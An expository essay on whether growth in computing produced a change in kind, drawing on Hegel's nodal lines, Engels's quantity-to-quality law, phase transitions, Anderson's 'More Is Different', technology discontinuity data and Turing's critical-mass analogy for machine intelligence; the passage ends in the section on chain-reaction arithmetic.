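# Quantity-to-quality transitions in computerisation and the rise of artificial intelligence

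## What it means for a change in amount to become a change in kind

A quantity-to-quality transition is a change in which adding more of the same thing produces something of a different kind. The standard example since Hegel has been water that gradually loses heat and then freezes. People have since applied the idea to computers, repeatedly claiming that the growth in computing since about 1950 had produced something new.

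The background to those arguments is total computerisation, the spread of computers and machine-readable records into nearly every activity of a society, from payrolls and tax files to letters, maps and photographs. (The phrase is a descriptive label and belongs to no particular thinker.) Artificial intelligence depends on both the computers, which run its calculations, and the records, which present-day systems learn from.

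On one view, computing and data accumulated until they produced a new kind of machine, one that does something earlier machines did not do at all. On the opposing view, AI continues a gradual process in which each generation of machines took over a little more work than the last, and the breaks people report come from how they measure performance. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) finds that recent progress owes more to larger systems than to scientific breakthroughs. Both sides can accept this finding and still disagree about whether the increase in scale produced a change in kind.

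### What has been accumulating

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random. During training, a program repeatedly runs new examples through the network and adjusts the parameters to make the desired output more likely. A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It learns in training that apples grow on trees, although, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out, nobody programs that fact in.

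Data are the examples a system learns from. In 1950 Claude Shannon built a mechanical mouse, Theseus, that learned a maze from 40 data points, one for each wall. According to Our World in Data, OpenAI's language model GPT-2 (2019) learned from about 4 billion tokens, which are chunks of text slightly shorter than a word on average, and GPT-4 (2023) learned from almost 13 trillion. The number of parameters has also grown, from 40 in Theseus to 175 billion in GPT-3.

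Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a system. The compute used to train AI models doubled roughly every two years from 1950 to 2010, and has doubled about every six months since then. Over a decade, the older pace multiplies compute by 32 and the newer one by about a million.

Any of these can serve as the control quantity, which someone increases while watching for a threshold, a value at which behaviour changes in kind. Choosing one is awkward because they tend to rise together. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which made "emergent" the usual word for abilities present in large models and absent in small ones, therefore includes charts against parameters as well as compute. Even "compute" is ambiguous. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put the past year's growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold, and the growth in capacity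 for running AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, at 4.6-fold.

### Four senses of a change in kind

The American philosopher Mortimer Adler tried to define "difference in kind" in a 1967 book and returned to the subject in *Intellect* (reprinted in 2020). Two runways differ in degree if one is longer, while a vertebrate and an invertebrate differ in kind because only one has a backbone. Adler calls a difference in kind "superficial" if an underlying difference in degree causes it, as differences in molecular motion cause the difference between ice and steam, and "radical" if no such cause accounts for it. Anyone who thinks that accumulated computing produced a new kind of thing is therefore asserting a superficial difference in kind. The term is less dismissive than it sounds, because Adler could find no secure example of a radical difference anywhere in nature below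 human beings.

*Identity and "The Difference"* (Economos, 1968) puts the scheme into symbols. *x* has property *Q* and *y* lacks it because some graded property *P* is above a critical threshold in *x* and below it in *y*. The paper also raises a good objection, using the example of temperature, which a crowd of molecules has and a single molecule does not. Physicists do not define temperature for one molecule, so the molecule doesn't lack it in the way an invertebrate lacks a backbone. Whether two things differ in kind may therefore depend on the model used to describe them.

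It helps to replace the one vague question with four narrower ones, which can have different answers for the same machine.

| Sense | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | A measured result leaps by far more than the step in the control quantity would suggest | How much earlier progress does this one step equal? |
| Bend | The result stays continuous, but its rate of change alters sharply | Do the stretches before and after need different slopes? |
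| New mechanism | The system starts to produce its results in a different way inside | Does disabling the suspected new part remove the result? |
| New description | The old terms no longer describe the system well | Does a shorter account in new terms predict what it will do? |

The size of a technological jump can be measured in years, by extending the old trend forward and counting how long it would have taken to reach the new value. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Katja Grace (2020) of AI Impacts, a project that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, applied this method to 37 technological trends and found ten events that clearly delivered more than a century of progress at once. Nuclear weapons are the starkest example. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives relative to the same weight of TNT had risen slowly from around 0.5 to 2, and in 1945 it rose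 to about 4,500.

Bends need only two slopes. Airspeed records rose by an average of 16 mph a year until the British jet Fairey Delta 2 flew in 1956, and by 129 mph a year from then until 1965, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*. (That flight was also a modest jump, worth 19 years.)

A new mechanism is harder to establish because no score measured from outside the system can show that one exists. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, calls for researchers to switch off or replace the internal part thought to produce an ability and see whether the ability disappears. Inspecting the internals can also distinguish systems that look identical from outside. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, describes a measure of a model's effective complexity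 that can distinguish two models with the same training loss, which is the error that training reduces.

The test for whether a system needs a new description comes from the study of complex systems. One can track a liquid molecule by molecule, or use fluid dynamics, which ignores individual molecules, has far fewer variables and still predicts the flow. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) treat this kind of compression as the minimum requirement for emergence, the appearance in a whole of properties that need their own description. They add that emergence does not have to be abrupt. By this standard, they find most claims of emergence in language models inadequate, because a surprising rise in a test score does not provide a new, smaller set of variables.

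### How the senses come apart

The land speed record shows a change of mechanism without a jump in speed. Until 1963 every record holder was a car that drove its own wheels. Jet-propelled vehicles followed, and AI Impacts (2019) found the first of them in line with the previous trend. The record's rate of increase then rose from 1.8 mph a year just before the second jet vehicle in 1964 to 164 mph a year just after it.

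A large change in amount can also happen without a change in kind. In the First World War the German army's Paris Gun, which was still a gun, sent shells about 25 miles up, when the previous record that Grace could find was around one mile. Grace suspects that such a weapon had been feasible for some time and that nobody had thought it worth building, given its small payload and poor accuracy. The steamship *Great Eastern* was a jump in size that did not change the trend that followed. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, lost money for years, and on many measures kept its record for four decades.

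Superconductors are materials that carry current without resistance when cold enough. Physicists had understood the accepted theory to rule out superconductivity above roughly 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at about that temperature, which was barely off the trend in record temperatures but very strange as physics. A year later, a related compound raised the record to over 90 kelvin. Someone tracking only the record temperatures would have dated the change in kind to the second discovery instead of the first.

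Much the same thing can happen inside a neural network. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained small networks to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. Over a stretch of training fixed in advance, the loss varied by less than 8% in each of 20 runs, so learning appeared from the loss curve to have nearly stopped. Over the same stretch, however, accuracy on sums outside the training set went from zero to above 90%, and the share of internal activity that depended only on the sum rose from about 2% to 12%.

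So evidence for one sense does not carry over to another. A sharp rise in test scores does not prove that there is a new mechanism, nor does finding one guarantee that scores will jump.

### A steady curve and a fixed bar

Many announcements about AI take the form "machines can now do X as well as people". Suppose a machine's ability at some task starts at 40 points and grows by 10% a year, while the human standard is 100. Suppose also that its performance varies between attempts in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points.

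| Year | Ability | Growth on previous year | Attempts that reach the human standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 9 | 94.3 | 10% | 13% |
| 10 | 103.7 | 10% | 77% |
| 11 | 114.1 | 10% | 99.8% |

The machine hardly ever succeeds in the first eight years, but three years later it hardly ever fails. It makes headlines in year 10, although it improved by 10% that year, as it had every year. The date of the change depends as much on the standard as on the machine. With a standard of 80 points, the machine passes in year 8, and with 120 it passes in year 12.

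In the fixed-bar effect, gradual improvement can sharply raise the chance of passing a fixed threshold. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) gives the example of an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle, whose jumps get gradually higher while the chance of clearing it rises sharply. In Zhao's general form, a pass-or-fail test measures only the probability that a continuous score *Z* exceeds a threshold *τ*, and that probability can change sharply while *Z* changes smoothly.

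Some such events are real, because the bar being crossed exists in the world. Windows on Theory makes this point about tasks with many steps, where one error can spoil the whole. If a task has twenty independent steps and a machine gets each right 90% of the time, it finishes the task correctly 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it does so 82% of the time. A customer who needs finished work will reasonably ignore the first machine and notice the second.

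Crossing the Atlantic was a threshold of this kind. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When Alcock and Brown managed it in 1919, they averaged around four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace estimates that the Wright brothers' first aircraft, if it had had the range, would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. The 1919 flight added sixteen years of gradual improvement to the record at once. The jump in crossing speed was real, but someone tracking aircraft speed and range separately could have foreseen it.

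### Axes, trends and gaps between measurements

Equal distances stand for equal amounts on a linear axis, while on a logarithmic axis they stand for equal multiples, so 1, 10 and 100 are evenly spaced. On a linear chart covering fifty years, the 10% curve stays in the bottom tenth for the first half of the period and then seems to take off. If the chart covers a hundred years instead, the apparent take-off comes decades later. On a logarithmic vertical axis, the same numbers form a straight line with no take-off.

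The horizontal axis can mislead just as easily. Charts of AI ability often show compute on a logarithmic scale because it covers so many powers of ten. A score exactly proportional to compute might be 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units. This is a straight line on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic one it stays nearly flat and then rises steeply. A score that gains ten points with every tenfold increase in compute is a straight line on the logarithmic axis, but on a linear one it rises quickly and then almost levels off.

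Plotting a result against time creates a different problem. The growth rate of compute changed around 2010, so a result that depends smoothly on compute can show a bend at the same time. Attributing the bend to the machines' inner workings therefore requires plotting the result against compute as well.

The size of a jump also depends on the trend one assumes came before it. Measured against linear or exponential growth, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time. But the warships that Grace used for comparison had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date, and against that curve the lead shrinks to 11 or 13 years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* counts eleven jumps of ten to a hundred years in the warships' tonnage under the usual assumptions, and none of more than ten years under the hyperbola. Analysts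 can reach such different counts in good faith because the historical data are too sparse to determine which curve is right.

Widely spaced measurements can make steady growth look like a jump, and they can also hide a real jump. Someone who tests the imaginary machine only in years 4 and 12 finds 59 points and then 126, and may well report a breakthrough. If another machine doubled its ability overnight in year 5 and otherwise stood still, readings taken only at the start and at year 10 would fit steady growth of about 7% a year. Adler's scheme, as Economos describes it, accounts for the false breakthrough as a "merely apparent" difference in kind, where two instances lie far apart and no intermediates happen to be available, although they could exist. Language models are prone to this problem because large ones are expensive, so developers train few sizes. In one much-discussed comparison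 that Krakauer and colleagues cite, the model sizes go from 13 billion parameters to 175 billion with none in between. A sudden threshold in that gap and a smooth climb across it would produce the same two points on the chart.

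## Water: Hegel, Engels and the physics of phase transitions

Widely spaced measurements can mislead, but the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831) argued that for some changes, even closely spaced ones will never reveal an intermediate stage. If a glass of water cools to one degree above freezing, then to a tenth of a degree and a hundredth, it is slightly colder at each reading but still entirely liquid.

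### Measure and the nodal line

Hegel used the word "measure" for the tie between what a thing is and how much of it there is. In *Science of Logic* (1812–1816), he writes that when its amount changes, a thing "has a range within which it remains indifferent to this alteration". Beyond that range its quality changes, and a new thing with its own range replaces it. Further change in the amount eventually goes beyond that range too, and so on without limit.

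Hegel called the whole sequence a nodal line, like a string with knots in it. Between the knots only the amount changes, and at each knot the quality changes as well. Water has one knot where it freezes and another where it boils. *Part One of the Encyclopedia of Philosophical Sciences*, Hegel's shorter treatment, adds the examples of metal oxides and the musical scale. *Hegel's Theory of Measure* (Carlson, 2003), a step-by-step commentary by an American law professor, explains the musical example. As someone plays up a keyboard, the pitch rises steadily and the notes seem unrelated to each other, until one suddenly agrees with the starting note.

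Two states on either side of a knot can differ in quality however close they are in amount. Hegel concludes that only the amount changes gradually and that "the transition is therefore a leap". He also objects to the common practice of explaining a change by pointing out that it was gradual. On Carlson's reading, this explanation assumes that the new thing already existed but was too small to notice, in which case nothing has come into being.

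The best-known version of the water example comes from a remark in the same work, quoted in *On rupture, closure and dialectic* (Burbidge, 1997). Cooling water "is hard all at once", without first passing through the consistency of paste. According to the next sentence of the remark, which is less often repeated, undisturbed water can stay fluid even at freezing point until a slight shock turns it solid. Physicists call this supercooling, and very pure droplets can stay liquid down to nearly −40 °C. Ice is the more stable form below 0 °C, but that threshold doesn't determine when ice will appear. An observer who knew nothing of supercooling might see water freeze abruptly at −10 °C and look for a threshold there.

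Some substances also harden gradually, which Hegel denied of water. Molten glass stiffens as it cools, with no sharp temperature at which it becomes solid. So water's leap from liquid to solid does not show that all substances harden this way.

Hegel extended the idea to politics. In the *Encyclopedia* he imagines a state of ten thousand square miles and four million people. A few thousand inhabitants more or less would not affect its constitution, but the constitution of a small Swiss canton would not suit a great kingdom. He is more cautious about such examples in the longer *Science of Logic*. According to Carlson, Hegel thought that measure applied fully only in mechanics, less well in living things and least of all in human affairs, where the fit between a state's constitution and its size yields no laws of measure.

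### Is every change a leap?

The British philosopher John McTaggart took Hegel's logic very seriously but thought that this part of it failed. Each idea in the *Science of Logic* is supposed to follow necessarily from the one before. In *A Commentary on Hegel's Logic* (1910), McTaggart argued that the chapters on quantity end with a claim about groups, that the units making up a quantity have some quality in common. The chapters on measure then start from a different claim, about what happens when an amount within each unit, such as its temperature, passes a limit. We can count ten horses together because they have something in common, but this doesn't tell us what would happen to each horse if its temperature rose.

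McTaggart found no argument leading from one idea to the other. He suspected that Hegel had expected measure to come next because it combines quality with quantity and experience is full of examples. If McTaggart is right, Hegel never showed that things must change along nodal lines. He described a pattern that some things follow, and we have to investigate whether a given thing does.

McTaggart also explains Hegel's reasoning for the claim that a change of quality takes no time. Suppose something changes from A to not-A. By the law of excluded middle, everything either has a given property or lacks it, so the thing is always either A or not-A. While it is A, the change has not begun, and once it is not-A, the change is over, which leaves no time for the change to occupy. A kettle of water turns into steam gradually only because its parts change one after another, each instantly. Where there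 are intermediate stages, as when ice becomes water before it becomes steam, the same reasoning applies to each step.

McTaggart offers this as an explanation of Hegel, not a criticism, but it is a problem for anyone who thinks leaps are a special kind of change. The reasoning uses only logic, so it applies to every change. A bath that warms slowly from 39 °C to 41 °C passes instantly from being no hotter than 40 °C to being hotter than that. If this counts as a leap, we learn nothing about water from being told that freezing is one.

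The ancient puzzle of the bald head shows the difficulty. It seems absurd that losing one hair could make a man bald. Yet if no single hair makes the difference, a man could lose them all and not be bald, which is just as absurd. Hegel discusses two Greek versions, a heap of wheat and a horse's tail, and accepts that at some point one more grain does make a heap. He compares them to the story of a peasant who kept adding ounces to his donkey's load until the donkey collapsed.

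The donkey differs from the bald man, though. When the donkey collapses, its height, its speed and its usefulness to the peasant all change at the same ounce, however anyone defines "overloaded". Whatever number of hairs we choose as the limit of baldness, nothing else about the man changes suddenly when he reaches it. Water is like the donkey. At 100 °C and ordinary pressure, its density, its stored heat and its resistance to compression all change together. McTaggart makes a related point that the numbers we give to the limits of liquid water, 32° and 212° Fahrenheit, are arbitrary, but where those limits lie is not. A change should count as a leap only if several separately measured properties change together in this way, at a value that nobody chose.

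### Engels turns it into a law of nature

Friedrich Engels (1820–1895), Karl Marx's collaborator, thought that Hegel had imposed laws of thought on the world instead of deriving them from it. His unfinished *Dialectics of Nature* lists three general laws of development, the first being "the transformation of quantity into quality". In nature, Engels writes, qualities change only "by the quantitative addition or subtraction of matter or motion", at a point exactly fixed for each case. By "motion" he means energy.

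The word "only" in Engels's formula makes a change of amount necessary for a change of quality, but not sufficient. One can accept the formula and still expect a growing pile of sand to remain sand. People who argue that accumulation must eventually produce something new usually want the stronger claim, that a large enough change of amount will bring about a change of quality. The name of the law suggests this stronger claim, and Engels's examples shift between the two.

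Engels's favourite examples came from chemistry. The paraffins are compounds of carbon and hydrogen with the general formula C*n*H2*n*+2, so each member of the series has one more carbon atom and two more hydrogen atoms than the one before. The first member, methane (CH4), is a gas. The highest member Engels knew of was hexadecane (C16H34), which he describes as a solid that melts at 21 °C. Repeatedly adding the same atoms in the same proportion had turned a gas into a solid. Modern figures for the first eight members show how this happens.

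| Carbon atoms | Compound | Boiling point | Rise on previous member | State at 20 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Methane | −162 °C | | Gas |
| 2 | Ethane | −89 °C | 73 | Gas |
| 3 | Propane | −42 °C | 47 | Gas |
| 4 | Butane | −1 °C | 41 | Gas |
| 5 | Pentane | 36 °C | 37 | Liquid |
| 6 | Hexane | 69 °C | 33 | Liquid |
| 7 | Heptane | 98 °C | 29 | Liquid |
| 8 | Octane | 126 °C | 28 | Liquid |

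The boiling point rises by steadily shrinking steps, with nothing unusual between butane and pentane. The state changes there because the room is at 20 °C. At 40 °C pentane would also be a gas, and at −10 °C butane would be a liquid. Engels mentions that chemists could predict the boiling points of undiscovered members from those of their neighbours "with fair certainty". He counts this in favour of his law, but the predictions work because the series is so smooth. The compounds are different substances, but the series is not evidence of a leap from gas to liquid, since it shows only a steadily rising boiling point passing room temperature.

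Another of his examples, the platinum wire that needs a minimum current before it glows, has the same weakness. A wire gives off radiation at any temperature, and the glow begins when enough of that radiation is visible to the human eye.

The chemical elements are a better example for Engels. In 1871 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev used gaps in his table of elements to predict an unknown element, eka-aluminium, and its approximate atomic weight and density. A few years later Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium, which fitted the prediction closely. Engels says Mendeleev made the prediction by unconsciously applying Hegel's law, and ranks it with the calculation that located Neptune. Neighbouring elements can differ abruptly. Neon, with ten protons in its nucleus, reacts with almost nothing, while sodium, with eleven, reacts violently with water.

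But Engels had the wrong control quantity. Like the chemists of his day, he thought an element's chemical behaviour depended on its atomic weight. It depends on the number of protons, which is why tellurium comes before iodine in the periodic table despite being heavier. Atomic weight usually rises with the number of protons, so chemists mistook it for the cause.

In *Anti-Dühring* (1878), a polemic against the philosopher Eugen Dühring, Engels took an example from human affairs, Napoleon's comparison of the French and Mameluke cavalry who fought each other in Egypt. The French rode badly but were disciplined, while the Mamelukes were superb horsemen who lacked discipline. According to Napoleon, two Mamelukes were more than a match for three Frenchmen, and a hundred of each were equal. Three hundred Frenchmen could generally beat three hundred Mamelukes, and a thousand Frenchmen always beat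 fifteen hundred Mamelukes.

On these figures, one Mameluke was worth more than one and a half Frenchmen in the smallest fight, exactly one in the fight between hundreds, and less than two-thirds of one in the largest. The ratio keeps falling as the fights get larger, and the French start to win once it drops below one. The figures are also one general's impression, and they favour his own side. Engels has an argument for a new mechanism, since riders need a minimum number, more than two or three, before they can form a closed order and fight to a plan. But both armies grew and only the French improved, because they already had an organisation that could use the extra men.

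### The same atoms in a different order

Engels's own account of the paraffins contains a problem for his formula, because some paraffins differ in quality without differing in the amount or kind of matter. From butane upwards, the same atoms can join in more than one way, forming compounds called isomers. Butane has two and pentane has three. In one form of butane the four carbon atoms make a chain, and in the other, isobutane, three of them surround the fourth. The first boils at about −1 °C and the second at about −12 °C.

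Engels saw isomers as the law "in yet another form", because the number of atoms in a molecule determines how many arrangements are possible. That is true and explains why methane has no isomers, but it does not explain why two isomers differ, since they have the same number of atoms.

Engels could appeal to the other half of his formula, because the two butanes store slightly different amounts of energy, or "motion". This defence fails for mirror-image molecules. They contain the same atoms joined in the same order, and no one has been able to measure a difference in their energy, but they differ as a left hand does from a right. One form of the compound carvone smells of spearmint, and its mirror image smells of caraway.

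The remaining defence is that nobody can turn one form into the other without adding energy and then removing it. This rescues the formula by making it a claim about processes rather than their results. But practically every physical change transfers some energy, including changes that leave quality alone. So the formula is false if it means that things which differ in quality must differ in amount, and nearly trivial if it means only that changing them involves energy. Engels expected his critics to switch from calling the law mystical to calling it trivial, and on this second reading they would have a point.

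A more recent defence, *On the Categories of Possibility, Limiting Conditions and the Qualitative Development Stages* (Fuchs-Kittowski, 2020), emphasises arrangement. Written for Engels's 200th birthday, it argues that new qualities appear when something restricts what the lower level could otherwise do. The laws of chemistry allow a vast number of reactions, but a living cell permits only very specific ones, and this restriction makes biological evolution possible. Whatever is biologically possible must be physically possible, but the reverse does not hold. The restrictions come from structure, selection, the influence of a whole on its parts and the way information links processes together.

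Fuchs-Kittowski also corrects Engels on chance. Engels treated chance as the surface appearance of an underlying necessity, whereas quantum physics has laws that give only probabilities, which leaves room for something really new. This account of how living things differ from their chemistry is more believable, and it is consistent with isomers. But it no longer explains the change by an increase in amount. The paper identifies no quantity whose increase produces life and no value at which it does so.

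Fuchs-Kittowski also argues that a living whole modifies its own parts in a way that "the mechanical whole of a computer" does not, and he warns against reducing people to automata. He assumes this contrast more than he establishes it. Still, his argument shows that a follower of Engels need not expect a large enough machine to become something new.

### Boiling, with and without a jump

At ordinary pressure, boiling is a clear jump. Liquid water at 100 °C is about 1,600 times as dense as the steam it gives off, and a tiny rise in temperature separates the two.

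However, the jump depends on plotting density against temperature. Heating a kilogram of water from freezing point to boiling point takes about 420 kilojoules. The temperature then stays constant while another 2,260 kilojoules turn the water into steam, and the share that has become steam grows in proportion to the heat supplied. A plot of total volume against heat therefore shows a straight slope with a bend at each end instead of a vertical jump. Boiling is gradual when measured against heat, which is the quantity Engels himself varied, since he spoke of adding "motion".

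At higher pressure, water boils at a higher temperature, and the liquid and steam differ less because the liquid has expanded and the steam is more compressed. The values below, from standard steam tables, are for water along its boiling curve. A megapascal (MPa) is about ten times atmospheric pressure.

| Boiling temperature | Pressure | Density of liquid (kg/m³) | Density of vapour (kg/m³) | Ratio |
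|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 °C | 0.1 MPa | 958 | 0.6 | 1,600 |
| 200 °C | 1.6 MPa | 865 | 7.9 | 110 |
| 300 °C | 8.6 MPa | 712 | 46 | 15 |
| 350 °C | 16.5 MPa | 575 | 114 | 5 |
| 370 °C | 21 MPa | 451 | 202 | 2.2 |
| 374 °C | 22 MPa | 322 | 322 | 1 |

The difference disappears in the last row, at the critical point, where the boiling curve ends. At higher temperatures and pressures there is only one fluid, which can be dense or thin but never separates into a liquid with vapour above it.

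Water can therefore turn into steam without boiling. In a strong cylinder, a piston can compress room-temperature water to 25 MPa, and a heater can then raise it to 400 °C at that pressure. The density falls steeply, especially above about 375 °C, but continuously. The piston then moves out, with the temperature held at 400 °C, until the pressure returns to atmospheric. Once cooled to 110 °C, the cylinder contains ordinary steam, just as if the water had boiled, but no bubble has formed and no surface has ever separated liquid from vapour.

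When water is taken round the critical point, the only way to say when it became vapour is to pick a density and call everything below it vapour. The law of excluded middle would then imply an exact instant of change, as it does for baldness. Whether liquid and vapour differ in kind or in degree therefore depends on the route between them, since water changes abruptly when it boils in a kettle but continuously when it goes round the critical point. Adler's scheme of differences, which asks whether intermediates could exist, likewise gives different answers depending on whether the pressure must stay atmospheric or may vary.

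Engels knew about the critical point, which the Irish chemist Thomas Andrews had shown in 1869 for carbon dioxide, at about 31 °C. In his 1885 preface to *Anti-Dühring*, Engels wrote that liquid and gas could become indistinguishable, and that the states of matter had therefore lost their "former absolute character". He welcomed this as proof that nature has no rigid boundaries. But he had also listed the critical point of gases among his nodal points, the places where quantity turns into quality, even though the abrupt change between liquid and gas disappears there.

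Nobody has found a comparable detour between liquid water and ice.

### Anderson: why size can matter

Boiling and freezing differ in symmetry. The laws that govern molecules are the same at every place and in every direction. A liquid is uniform in the same way on average, so it looks the same after it is shifted or turned. A crystal is not, because its atoms sit in rows, and shifting it by half the distance between two neighbouring atoms gives a different arrangement. The laws do not determine where the rows lie, so the crystal is in one of many equally possible arrangements. Physicists say that it has broken the symmetry of the laws.

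Of Hegel's two examples, water turning to ice is better than water turning to steam. Liquid and vapour share the same symmetry, so a route can connect them without changing it. Liquid and crystal have different symmetries, and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau argued in 1937 that every route between them must therefore cross a line where the symmetry changes, and that a melting curve cannot end at a critical point as a boiling curve does. The law of excluded middle applies here as it does to baldness, but nobody chose where to draw the line between liquid and crystal. The argument does not apply to glass, which keeps the disorder of the liquid.

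A symmetry can break without a jump. When iron cools below about 770 °C, it can be magnetic without an external field. Its magnetism then points in one direction, although the laws of physics are the same in every direction. The magnetism grows continuously from zero as the iron cools below this temperature, so a graph of its strength against temperature has a sharp bend at about 770 °C.

The American physicist Philip Anderson built an argument about science as a whole around broken symmetry in *More Is Different* (1972), a short essay in *Science*. He accepted reductionism, the view that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but rejected what he called the constructionist hypothesis, the idea that someone who knew those laws could work out the rest of the world from them. The sciences form a sequence in which each studies things made from the parts studied by the one before: particle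 physics, the physics of many particles, chemistry, molecular biology and so on up to the social sciences. At each stage, Anderson argued, scientists need new concepts and generalisations, and finding them takes as much inspiration as finding the fundamental laws did.

He used a series of molecules to show why size matters. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen can pass through the base by a quantum effect called tunnelling, which turns the pyramid inside out some thirty billion times a second. Over any ordinary stretch of time, the molecule therefore has no preferred orientation, consistent with the symmetry of the laws of physics. Hydrogen phosphide, which has the same shape and is twice as heavy, flips about a tenth as often. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier again, and no one has observed it flip, although theory still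 allows it. For a sugar molecule of about forty atoms, it is no longer reasonable to expect a flip. The sugars that living things make all twist the same way and stay that way.

The same laws govern all four molecules, but larger molecules would take so long to visit both orientations that symmetry stops being a useful guide to their behaviour. Handedness, which physicists can ignore in ammonia, becomes one of the most important facts about a sugar. In a crystal, the same kind of change produces rigidity. If you push one end of a ruler, the other end moves, and we can predict how from a few stiffness constants without following the atoms. Krakauer and colleagues require this kind of compression before they call something emergent.

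Anderson closed by citing Marx as saying that quantitative differences become qualitative ones. He thought the point was clearer in an exchange between F. Scott Fitzgerald, who remarked that the rich are different from us, and Ernest Hemingway, who agreed that they have more money. But Anderson's argument is narrower than Engels's law, and stronger for it. It gives a reason why size matters in particular systems, and it does not imply that everything changes in kind if there is enough of it, since a bigger pile of sand, for example, breaks no new symmetry.

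The essay also makes a point about sharpness that is easy to miss. Strictly speaking, phase transitions are sharp only in the limit of infinitely many parts. In the simplest models, everything one can measure about a system in equilibrium follows from a single sum,

*Z* = Σ exp(−*E*ᵢ / *kT*),

which has one term for each state *i* the whole system can be in. *E*ᵢ is the energy of that state, *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is a constant. Each term changes smoothly with temperature, and a finite number of smooth terms add up to something smooth. A true break can appear only when the number of terms becomes infinite. The same is true of the thresholds that mathematicians find in networks with randomly placed links.

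A rough calculation shows how quickly a smooth change comes to look like a break. In it, a clump of *N* water molecules at ordinary pressure must be either all liquid or all vapour. Turning liquid into vapour at the boiling point takes about 13*kT* of energy per molecule. If the absolute temperature is above the boiling point by a small fraction *t*, the odds in favour of vapour are about exp(13*Nt*) to one. These odds give the number of degrees over which the chance of finding vapour rises from 10% to 90%.

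| Molecules in the clump | Temperature range of the change |
|---|---|
| 10 | 13 degrees |
| 1,000 | 0.13 degrees |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 degrees |
| One gram of water (about 3 × 10²²) | 4 × 10⁻²¹ degrees |

The model ignores surfaces and mixtures of liquid and vapour, so a real clump of molecules would behave less simply. But the temperature range over which boiling happens is inversely proportional to the number of molecules that have to change together. Ten molecules would boil gradually enough to follow with a thermometer. A gram of water also boils smoothly in principle, but over a range too narrow for any thermometer to detect.

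## Critical mass: Turing, von Neumann and Good on self-amplifying machines

A gram of water seems to boil at an exact temperature because so many molecules have to change together. Chain reactions, by contrast, are abrupt because each event sets off more events of the same kind. Between 1948 and 1965, three mathematicians who had worked on early computers, Alan Turing, John von Neumann and I. J. Good, each suggested that machines might have a threshold of this sort.

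### Turing's atomic pile

In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with how well a machine could play an imitation game through typed messages. Near the end, he returned to Ada Lovelace's 1843 objection that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer could do only what people knew how to order it to do. On this view, a machine given an idea responds briefly and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer.

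Turing compared an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile, the name at the time for a nuclear reactor. In a small pile, the disturbance the neutron causes dies away. In a large enough pile, it grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds were below the critical size, since an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few are above it, and a single idea can lead them to a whole theory. He then asked whether anyone could make a machine above the critical size. He offered no proof that anyone could, and described this passage and the next as "recitations tending to produce belief".

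The size of a pile matters because neutrons escape through its surface. When an atom of uranium-235 splits, it releases about 2.4 neutrons on average, so the reaction keeps going if at least 42% of them split another atom. The rest escape or are absorbed by atoms that don't split. Doubling a pile's dimensions multiplies its volume by eight but its surface area by only four, so a smaller share of neutrons escapes. Turing did not say what corresponds to the surface in a mind. His comparison therefore illustrates what passing the threshold would be like, but gives no reason to think that extra memory or speed would take a machine past it.

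### The arithmetic of a chain reaction

Suppose that each idea triggers *k* more on average. One idea from outside leads to *k* ideas, which lead to *k*² more, and so on, so the total is

*S* = 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

The terms after the first add up to *k* times the whole series, so *S* = 1 + *kS* and *S* = 1/(1 − *k*). This holds only if *k* is below 1. At 1 or above, the terms do not shrink and the total grows without limit.

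| *k* | Total after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 10.5 | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 11 | 101 | 1,001 | None |
| 1.01 | 11.6 | 173 | 2.1 million | None |

Raising *k* from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.04 to the final total, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 50. A smooth rise in *k* can therefore produce a jump in the result, and once *k* reaches 1, the response no longer ends. Ideas trigger further ideas by the same mechanism whether *k* is 0.5 or 1.01.

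However, the threshold is sharp only in the long run. After ten rounds, the totals for 0.99 and 1.01 are almost the same, so it would be hard to tell from those rounds alone which chain was going to stop.

An average of more than one reply per idea does not guarantee that any particular chain will keep going. If the number of replies to each idea varies randomly around an average of 1.1 (in a Poisson distribution), a single idea has only about an 18% chance of starting a chain that never dies out, so a mind above Turing's critical size could still let most of the ideas it receives die out. At an average of 2, the chance is about 80%.

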